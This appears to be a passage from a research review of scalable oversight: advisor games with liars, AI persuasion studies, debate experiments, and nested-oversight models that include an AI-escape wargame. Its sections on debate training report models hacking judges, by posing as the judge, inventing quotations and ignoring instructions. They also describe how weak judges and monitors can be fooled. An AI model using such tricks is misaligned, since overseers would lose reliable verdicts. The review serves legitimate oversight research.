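In 2023, a small group tried a version of this with people as advisors. LessWrong's *Chess*, an index of posts, dates the proposal to October 25. The experiment was meant to explore whether people could use AI advice on alignment when some of the advisors might be lying. In each game, a weak player faced a computer opponent and had three stronger advisors, two of whom secretly wanted the player to lose. The advisors discussed each move with the player in a text chat and could not use chess programs.

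The player won the first game without working out whom to trust, and at the end thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest advisor. The organiser roughly estimated that the player was rated 800 to 900 and the opponent 1,200 to 1,300, so the player would have won about one game in eleven without help. The advisors' ratings went up to about 1,600. The liars recommended good moves early on to gain trust, but then had few chances to exploit it. At one point the honest advisor suggested a bad move and a liar talked the player out of it. Later the player refused a strong sacrifice that the honest advisor recommended, because it looked like a trick.

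The second player was new to chess, had advisors rated around 1,900, and lost. Because the player couldn't follow more than a move or two ahead, the advisors argued mostly from general principles. The honest advisor found it harder to show that his recommendations were better. With little time left, one liar recommended capturing a rook. The honest advisor called this a terrible mistake, but the player took the rook anyway and lost his queen. Afterwards, the player said he had been sure that this liar was lying, although he hadn't realised there were two liars.

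The second game suggests that a large gap can leave a principal unable to tell good arguments from bad ones. But the second player also had trouble with chess notation and faced a different opponent. Some participants thought such confusion should count, since people handling AI advice on alignment would be confused too. The organiser never ran a third game, and one win in two is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

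The games also differed from the situation they were meant to represent. The player had three advisors and could compare what they said, which a principal with one advisor can't do. Given enough time, the advisors could also have played a disputed position out to the end and shown who was right. The organiser wanted to prevent this because people can't fully try out an alignment plan before relying on it, but participants pointed out that discussing a line of play is hard to separate from playing it. One participant suggested that language models with access to chess programs could play all the roles many times, though this would not show how people respond.

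### Experiments on persuasion

There is much more evidence on how well AI systems persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with almost 19,000 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the AI systems were instructed to persuade by giving information.

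The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's agreement, compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
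|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers estimated individual results for 275 people, and none of them was as persuasive on average as the AI.

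The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When limited to about the debaters' speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. A protocol could therefore reduce an advisor's influence by limiting how much it says, but people reported learning less from the restricted AI and found its arguments weaker.

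In a fourth experiment, people received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence on average, and the AI by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied about the policy proposals, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. One conversation does little lasting damage. But the experiments did not test repeated conversations, and a principal may consult an advisor every day.

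### What persuasion shows about deception

These results don't show that an AI system can make a careful principal believe something false. The topics were political proposals, on which people can reasonably disagree, and the AI was told to inform people. Nobody asked the participants to check what they heard, and they had no reason to suspect a hostile advisor. An overseer who knows the advisor may be lying and can look things up is better protected.

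Participants were almost completely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Persuaders who made more false claims were hardly more likely to strike people as liars (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. If raters like these trained an advisor, their approval would do little to discourage false claims. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about a topic beforehand, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among those who knew more.

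Together with the oversight experiments, this suggests that a stronger advisor can teach people more and also mislead them more. People gain on average by listening to an advisor that is honest and usually right, but if it has reasons to mislead them, they can't rely on noticing when it does.

### What economists' models say

Economists have long studied people who hire someone better informed than themselves. In a principal-agent model, the principal delegates a task to an agent whose work they can't fully observe, and tries to set rewards that make good work worthwhile for the agent. The agent usually earns something extra, called an agency rent, because the principal can't monitor it perfectly.

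For example, suppose a principal pays an agent a bonus whenever a report looks good. Careful work costs the agent 10 dollars and makes the report look good 90% of the time, while careless work costs nothing and makes it look good 50% of the time. If the principal can't fine the agent, careful work pays only if the bonus is at least:

10 / (0.9 − 0.5) = 25 dollars

The agent then receives 22.50 dollars on average for work that costs 10, so its rent is 12.50. If careless reports look good 80% of the time, the bonus has to be 100 dollars and the rent is 80. If careless reports look good as often as careful ones, no bonus can make careful work worthwhile for the agent. If a wider capability gap makes bad advice harder to recognise, it can therefore make honest advice more expensive, or impossible to secure with a bonus.

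An AI system could gain computing power or influence in a similar way, even if it doesn't want money. Competition can reduce the rent because a principal with several similar agents can choose the one that demands the least.

The economist Robin Hanson argued that principal-agent models are evidence against Christiano's account of how AI could lead to disaster. He took the account to require enormous agency rents, and the models usually produce modest ones. Christiano replied that ordinary rents would be enough, because AI systems could gradually accumulate wealth and influence while people also grew richer. In his view, the greatest danger would come later, if the two groups came into conflict. Principal-agent models estimate how much an agent gains but don't cover how it uses those gains.

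Principal-agent models also rarely cover agents that are much cleverer than their principals. Two researchers who searched the literature and consulted specialists found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett told the researchers that a model without this assumption is easy to write. For example, a principal might reward an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide, expecting it to capture the gas, without knowing about a chemical reaction that would remove the gas but kill everyone. Economists rarely study such cases because the result follows directly from assuming that the principal is unaware of an option, so the lack of disasters in their models is not evidence that delegation to AI is safe.

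### When questioning a single advisor can verify its claim

A principal can sometimes verify a claim by questioning an advisor they don't trust, however capable it is. The repeated checks in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allow this if they have at least a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the advisor says. If the principal also knows roughly how often they themselves make mistakes, they can limit in advance the chance of ever accepting a false claim.

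Suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule meets all of its 100 requirements for speakers and rooms. The organiser checks requirements at random, and may pick the same one twice. If the schedule breaks ten requirements, 29 checks have about a 95% chance of finding a problem. If it breaks only one, the organiser needs about 300 checks for the same chance, and checking the whole list would be quicker. Random checks are therefore weak protection against a hostile advisor that hides a single serious flaw.

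Some tasks have checks that work however small the error is. An advisor might claim that multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, gives a third, C. Instead of repeating the multiplication, the principal can choose a random list x of zeros and ones and test whether:

A × (B × x) = C × x

If C is wrong anywhere, this test fails at least half the time, so a false claim has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests. If the principal also makes a mistake in 5% of tests, that chance rises to at most about 5%, while a true claim still passes all five about 77% of the time. The capability gap doesn't matter here because the advisor can't predict x and can't change the result of the arithmetic by arguing.

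The advisor must also have no control over which checks count. The principal can ask any follow-up questions that seem useful, but must decide in advance how often to check at random. A clear explanation may help the principal choose what to check next, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. By this standard, the participants who looked for contradictions in 2022 and 2025 were not verifying the assistant's answers, because nobody knew how often a false answer would lead to a contradiction.

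Breaking an argument into small steps doesn't guarantee that people can check it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges detected some faulty arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

The paper's own simulations used a language model as the principal, which questioned an advisor model about difficult exam questions and accepted some of its answers without changes. These answers were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. The principal also rejected most of the wrong answers that the advisor deliberately defended. No people took part, so the simulations can't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

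## Whether debate helps more or less as the gap widens

A principal who can't verify one advisor's claims may do better with two advisors who expose each other's mistakes. In theory, this works even when both advisors are far more capable than the judge. In experiments, debate usually helps a judge who lacks information that the debaters have. When the judge lacks ability instead, debate helps some judges, makes no difference to others and misleads a few. The size of the gap doesn't reliably predict which of these will happen.

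### Early experiments

The first tests with people used hard questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a story and the judge couldn't. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that this held for skilled human debaters but not for GPT-4. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success with language models in a similar test. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped more.

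Hiding the text from the judge makes the problem easier for debaters, because they can quote the passage that settles the question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text too. On the tasks where Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge, judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone. Carro and colleagues point out that debate could reduce accuracy on these tasks if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. If this pattern is general, debate works best when the capability gap is moderate.

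It is also unclear how much judges learn from the debaters' replies to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compares debate with double consultancy, in which two advisors argue for opposing answers but never see each other's arguments. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after double consultancy. Either the debaters weren't really refuting each other or judges gained little from the refutations.

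### What to compare debate with

Whether debate seems to work depends partly on what it is compared with. If experimenters hide a text from the judge, a judge who answers alone has less information than one who reads a debate that quotes it. Most researchers have therefore used consultancy as the baseline, with the consultant arguing for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this baseline is too weak, because beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. Letting an honest consultant choose its own answer would not help, because a judge could then do well by believing it.

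The agent score difference avoids both problems by comparing what an advisor earns for arguing each way. In its simplest form, it is:

log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Suppose a consultant can raise the judge's confidence to 80% when arguing for the true answer (p_true) and to 60% when arguing for the false one (p_false). The difference, log(p_true) − log(p_false), is then about 0.29. In a debate between identical debaters who speak at the same time, the judge reads both cases together, so p_true and p_false add up to 100%. If the judge is 80% confident in the true answer, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.2), or about 1.39, a much stronger incentive to be honest.

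Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Some of the advisors had a calculator and the judge did not. Debate gave the strongest incentive for honesty. Consultancy gave a weaker incentive than rewarding the advisor for agreeing with a judge who answered alone. It also did worse than having the judge read a single argument without asking questions, so talking to the consultant seems to have made this judge easier to manipulate. The test was small, but it suggests that some of debate's reported success comes from comparing it with consultancy, which does harm.

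### People and language models as judges

Carro and colleagues compared people and language models as judges of debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each debater made three statements of up to 100 words. Judges chose between a true and a false claim, read the debate and chose again. The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments, one of which tested ordinary debate with a single judge.

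In that experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident. But the debate group began well below chance, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% if everyone had guessed after reading. Judging from the percentages, the group had about 92 members, so the final figure has a margin of error of around ten points either way. Debate probably helped these people, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time.

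Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Of everyone who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who reported at least 75% confidence. An overseer could therefore act on confident verdicts and get more help with the rest, though only 28% of verdicts would meet a threshold of 85% confidence.

The language models knew more about the subjects than the people did, and debate changed their accuracy in both directions:

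| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |

Claude Sonnet 4 also became less accurate after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate was not the only format that hurt its accuracy. Gemma 3 4B, a small model much less capable than the debaters, lost the most accuracy. People were presumably much less capable than the debaters too, yet they improved, so a large gap can't fully explain the losses.

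Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Many of these facts were probably in the language models' training data, and some models were already so accurate before the debates that they had little room to improve. Debate was less effective at changing beliefs. When the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to hold a false general belief, debates raised its accuracy from 3.5% to only 20.2%. With the same kind of instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

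### Panels of judges

Discussing a debate did not make judges more accurate in Carro and colleagues' experiment with groups of people. Individual accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after participants read the debate, though this could be due to chance, and was 62.2% after they discussed it for up to ten minutes. Groups that voted without discussion did well.

Language models did worse when they had to agree. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 49.0% of the time by majority verdict after the debate, but 44.0% of the time after they had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority often gave in, whether or not they were right. Without a consensus rule, 25.8% of minority judges with the correct belief abandoned it, compared with 17.7% of those with the false belief.

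Panels made up of different models did better. Their minority judges were more likely to correct a mistake than to abandon a correct answer, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers also gave these judges different personal backgrounds to imitate, so it's unclear whether the models or the backgrounds made the difference. Adding two language models to a discussion with a person raised the person's accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could be due to chance.

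A developer who can afford several judges would therefore do better to collect independent votes than to ask for a joint decision.

### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines whether debate gives developers more accurate training labels. A strong model, the proposer, answers a programming or logic problem. A second copy, the critic, generates a response agreeing or disagreeing with the answer, with reasons. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is right.

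Accuracy can make a judge look good even if the judge never catches a mistake. If the proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who always agrees is also right 60.8% of the time. The researchers instead used macro-F1, which averages the judge's separate scores on right and wrong answers. A judge who always agrees gets 0.76 on right answers and zero on wrong ones, for an average of 0.38.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems to the same study. The consultant defended its own answer instead of one the experimenters had assigned, which made the consultancy less artificial than usual. The experimenters also let the judge see the answer with no further argument. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 for each pair of models.

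| Task | Stronger model / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
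| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for five of the eight pairs. It was well ahead of the answer alone in only three cases and somewhat ahead in a fourth, the larger Qwen pair on mathematics. For the gpt-oss pair on mathematics, debate beat consultancy only because the consultant's arguments made the judge perform worse.

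*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. If the judge alone assesses 70% of answers correctly, it can gain 15 percentage points by deferring to a critic that assesses 85% correctly, but it gains nothing by deferring to one that also manages only 70%. A judge that checks the critic's claims could in principle be more accurate than either the critic or the judge alone, because it could accept the good claims and reject the rest.

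The judges seem to have often deferred to the critics. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made more mistakes on harder questions, which would account for some of this drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly approved whatever the critic said. Such deference works as long as the critic is honest and well informed, but it would give a hostile critic control of the verdict.

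One commenter objected that the set-up was a way of helping a grader, not adversarial debate, since the critic could agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 favoured debate, because that metric is higher for judges who accept and reject answers in more equal numbers. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures, which still favoured debate over consultancy in the same five cases, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

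The judge did about as well after reading only the answer and the critic's first comment as after a full debate, so a developer using untrained models could skip the later rounds. The critic and judge came from the same company in every pair, so they may have shared blind spots that a critic from another company would have exposed.

### Letting the advisors change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes that advisors should try to settle their disagreement instead of each defending an answer. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the premise or step that divides them and decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They can do this for up to five turns before a weaker judge decides.

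The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two advisors was right at first:

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

On average, judges who saw a debate did no better than if they had tossed a coin between the two advisors' answers, which would have made them right 50% of the time. Debate's apparent large improvement on the judge alone came from narrowing the choice to two answers. Double consultancy did better than debate, so the exchange between debaters may have made the better arguments harder for these judges to recognise.

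Disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges most, and the reason is that it leaves them less to decide. If q is the chance that the judge picks the right advisor when they still disagree, then approximately:

accuracy = chance that both advisors agree on the truth + chance that they still disagree × q

In a debate the advisors never agree, so accuracy is q, which falls towards 50% as the judge becomes weaker. Suppose that in disagreement resolution the advisors settle on the truth 60% of the time, settle on a falsehood 36% of the time and fail to agree the other 4%. A judge who guesses is then right 62% of the time, and one who always picks correctly is right 64%. Debate would be more accurate only if q were above about 63%. The experiments fit this account. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisors, the weakest judges gained 6.3 points on average from using disagreement resolution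 instead of debate, while stronger judges lost about three points.

Deferring to the advisors when they agree is useful if they are honest, but it removes most of the oversight. The advisors agreed in at least 96% of cases, and in one check the judge adopted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. If two advisors agree on a falsehood, the judge will almost always accept it. The researchers assume that the advisors generally follow instructions and reason reliably. Always trusting the better advisor would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution, although a judge may not know which advisor is better.

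### Debate as a training signal

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Training can change how well debate works because the debaters learn to do whatever wins. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that judges were about four percentage points more accurate when the debaters had practised against copies of themselves. Similar training for consultants did not improve judges' accuracy.

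*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces the human raters in RLHF with an AI judge. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training, judged whether each answer was right. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic arguing against its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on each debate. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

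The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The solver began slightly below this and soon overtook it, so the capability gap went from negative to positive during training. Without a critic, the solver learned to hack the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

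With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks. The judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. The peak itself was only a little higher:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
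| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers, by the measure used in weak-to-strong generalization. This figure comes from three training runs without debate, four with it and one with correct answers. The researchers also made the model learn four times more slowly in debate to keep training stable. A model that learns more slowly might take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, so this could explain some of the difference.

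They also tested a weaker judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge faster than the stronger one. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. The reply did not help when the judge was stronger. This is some of the best evidence that a longer debate can partly make up for a weaker judge. The result differs from Elasky and colleagues' finding that replies add little, perhaps because their models had not trained on the debate or because their judges could reason at length.

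The researchers do not fully understand why debate kept the judge's verdicts reliable. The critic's arguments were only partly honest. With the stronger judge, the critic pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. With the weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the solver answered with accusations in capital letters. In one version, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for winning and learned to attack them anyway. When they told the solver to give wrong answers, it also learned to ignore its instructions and solved the problems correctly, because correct solutions were easier to defend.

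### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

The critic can hack the judge too. In preliminary runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words kept the game balanced, but the limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

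The same paper describes related work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen models on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Their critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh, emotional language. In a version where the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solution first, then condemn it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The proposer still became more accurate, apparently because a correct solution had a better chance of being accepted than an incorrect one.

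A developer who only wants good solutions might accept this, since users need never see the critic. But the judge's verdicts would no longer be a reliable guide to which solutions to trust. Possible remedies are to penalise a critic when the proposer shows that its objection is false, or to have both sides make their final statements at the same time. Nobody has shown that such fixes would keep working after further training.

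The evidence is mixed on how much the critic needs to learn. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training with less compute by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the most successful. Adding a critic made the results more accurate, but optimising the critic added little. In the DeepMind experiments, however, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

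Critics may be better at judging solutions than at convincing a judge. The DeepMind researchers found that a critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic for the critic to learn from. If this is typical, making debaters stronger will help little beyond a certain point unless judges also get better at recognising sound arguments.

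### When checking a few facts makes things worse

One researcher tested whether it is safer to let a weak judge check some of the debaters' claims, using debates about three invented worlds. The debaters, two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, had full descriptions of the worlds, but the judge did not. The judge could choose a few statements from the debate and ask a separate model whether the description supported them. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

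| Facts checked | Judge as large as the debaters | Much smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Each figure comes from 318 debates. The larger judge clearly did worse with one or two checks than with none. The smaller judge also seemed to do worse, but this result is less certain. In another 39 debates, the larger judge could make 20 checks and made no mistakes.

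Limited checking can mislead a judge when the checker rejects a statement that is essentially true. In one debate, the honest side said that a state had paid a penalty without dispute. The description confirmed the payment but did not mention a dispute, and the checker rejected the statement. The judge then distrusted the honest debater. This was the more common of the two failures for the larger judge, and better rules for the checker might prevent much of it.

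The smaller judge usually failed in the second way, by confirming a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and concluding that the debater's whole argument was sound. Suppose a debater claims that a blockade ruined a country and mentions that the country lost its supply of tin. The judge can confirm the loss of tin without learning whether the country recovered by switching to iron. A debater that knew which kinds of statements the judge was likely to check could fill its case with true statements of those kinds.

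The judge therefore needs to choose checks that distinguish between the two answers, which takes some of the ability it lacks. Letting the opponent choose what to check, as theoretical versions of debate do, might help, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Separating the judge's ability from the gap

In most of these experiments, the judge's ability changes together with the gap. If researchers keep the same debaters and switch to a weaker judge, the gap widens, but the new judge is also worse at following arguments, remembering the question and obeying instructions. A poor result might mean that the debaters are too far ahead, or only that the judge is too weak to follow any debate. The first would be worrying for people who want to oversee superhuman systems, but the second might not apply to them.

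In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, two pairs of models had almost equal capability gaps on code but very different results from debate. Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the problems alone and its judge solved 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 points. For the gpt-oss pair, the figures were 67.7% and 59.0%, a gap of 8.7 points. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 points for the Qwen judge and by 1.4 points, which could be chance, for the gpt-oss judge, so something other than the size of the gap must have mattered. The Qwen judge was stronger, which fits Elasky and colleagues' later suggestion that a judge must reach a minimum level of ability before debate helps. But the models also differed in how their developers had trained them, and the Qwen critic had a larger advantage over its judge at spotting wrong answers than the gpt-oss critic did.

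A model with a low score can also still be a capable judge. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic problems, 50 percentage points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but debate still helped it a great deal as a judge. The logic problems were much harder than the programming ones, and a judge may be able to check a solution that it couldn't have found itself.

A better experiment would pair every judge with every set of debaters on the same questions. With three levels of each, the gaps in percentage points might be:

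| Judge's accuracy alone | Debaters at 55% | Debaters at 70% | Debaters at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| 55% | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| 70% | −15 | 0 | 15 |

If only the gap matters, debate should help equally in the three cells with a gap of 15 points. If only the judge's ability matters, the benefit should be the same across each row, and if only the debaters' ability matters, it should be the same down each column. A mixture of causes would be harder to separate, because the two abilities determine the gap, so researchers can't change one of the three while holding the other two fixed. They could still test whether the benefit shrinks towards the upper right of the table, where weak judges face the strongest debaters.

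Researchers should measure the benefit of debate as the judge's improvement over seeing the proposed answers without any argument, using questions hard enough that even the best judge has room to improve. Each ability level should include models from several companies, so that researchers don't mistake the habits of one model family for an effect of ability. The debaters should sometimes defend false answers, since researchers can't learn how easily a judge is misled if the debaters are always honest. To detect a difference in accuracy of five percentage points between two conditions 80% of the time, researchers would need roughly 1,600 judgements in each. Collecting that many is cheap with language models but expensive with people, and Carro and colleagues had fewer than 100 in their main debate group.

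Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment after training the debaters against each judge. A judge who performs well before this training may do much worse once the debaters have had thousands of debates to find the judge's weaknesses.

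## Whether many small steps are safer than one large step

Iterated amplification, Wyeth's protocol and Clymer's plan for AI researchers all replace one large capability gap with a series of smaller ones, which makes each check easier. But a longer series gives a hostile or faulty system more chances to pass a check it should fail, and if it passes, it then checks the next system.

In Engels and colleagues' model of this trade-off, the outcome depends on how much the task favours the overseer over an equally capable evader.

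### How the model of a chain works

Each AI system has separate Elo ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight. Each rating is flat at low levels of general ability, rises as ability increases, and then becomes flat again. The slope of the rising part is the number of rating points added per point of general ability, and it can differ between the two ratings.

Suppose the developers trust a system with a general rating of 1,000 and want to use one rated 1,800. In a chain of four equal steps, the trusted system checks one rated 1,200, which then checks one rated 1,400, and so on. The Elo formula gives the chance that each check succeeds. The chain succeeds only if every check does:

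chain success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Four independent checks that each have a 90% chance of success all succeed about 66% of the time. Smaller steps raise each check's chance of success but require more checks, all of which must succeed. If the first overseer's rating has already levelled off, a more capable overseer would be no better at the job. Extra steps then only add risk, so a single step is best.

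### Results from four games

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes by having language models play four games against each other. In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the evaders. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player secretly working against them. In the code game, the overseer inspects a program for a hidden fault. In the wargame, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from the company developing it, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens.

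The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that a chain succeeds across a gap of 400 general points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Evader's rating as ability rises | Chain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Code | Rises slightly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
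| Wargame | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The pattern of slopes in debate was similar on three of the four question sets, but on the other, neither judges nor debaters improved much with ability.

The wargame has favourable slopes but the lowest success rate, because the overseer starts so far behind the evader. If even the best chain succeeds only 9.4% of the time, a single check can't succeed more often, so the overseer must be rated at least 390 points below the evader.

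The 10.0% for code may be too pessimistic. In the tests, the strongest evaders hardly ever won more than half their games against even the weakest overseers. Stronger evaders did better mainly because more of their programs worked, and the faults in working programs were no harder to find. That advantage stops growing once all of a model's programs work, but Engels and colleagues assumed the line would keep rising.

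All four estimates extend the lines beyond the data, since the general ratings of the tested models spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. Extending the lines further gives even lower success rates. In a summary of the work, Engels and colleagues report that success falls close to zero at a gap of about 1,000 points, except in debate, where it levels off at around 50%. For comparison, they cite American safety standards that allow fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 flight hours and less than one damaged nuclear reactor core per 10,000 years.

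### When extra steps help

The formula is simplest when both slopes are 1. Let G be the gap in general ability and n the number of steps. Let E be the overseer's edge, which is how far its rating exceeds that of an evader with the same general ability. Then:

chain success = 1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − E)/400))^n

The next table applies this formula to a gap of 800 points. The percentages are worked examples and do not come from the paper.

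| Overseer's edge | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 200 | 3% | 6% | 6% | 3% |
| 400 | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

With an edge of 400 points, the overseer is 400 points behind in a single step and wins 9% of the time. With two steps, it is level with the evader in each and wins each half the time, so it wins both 25% of the time. With four steps, it is 200 points ahead in each and wins all four 33% of the time.

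Each step beyond the fourth adds more risk to the chain than it removes. An overseer with a 400-point edge loses one game in 11 even against an evader no more capable than itself, and making the steps smaller can't reduce the risk of each check below that. With 20 steps, the chance of success is back to 9%.

When the game gives the overseer no advantage, the overseer is behind in every step, however small. Using two steps instead of one slightly lowers the chance that oversight succeeds, and each further step lowers it again. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case, and their calculations suggest the same whenever the game favours the evader.

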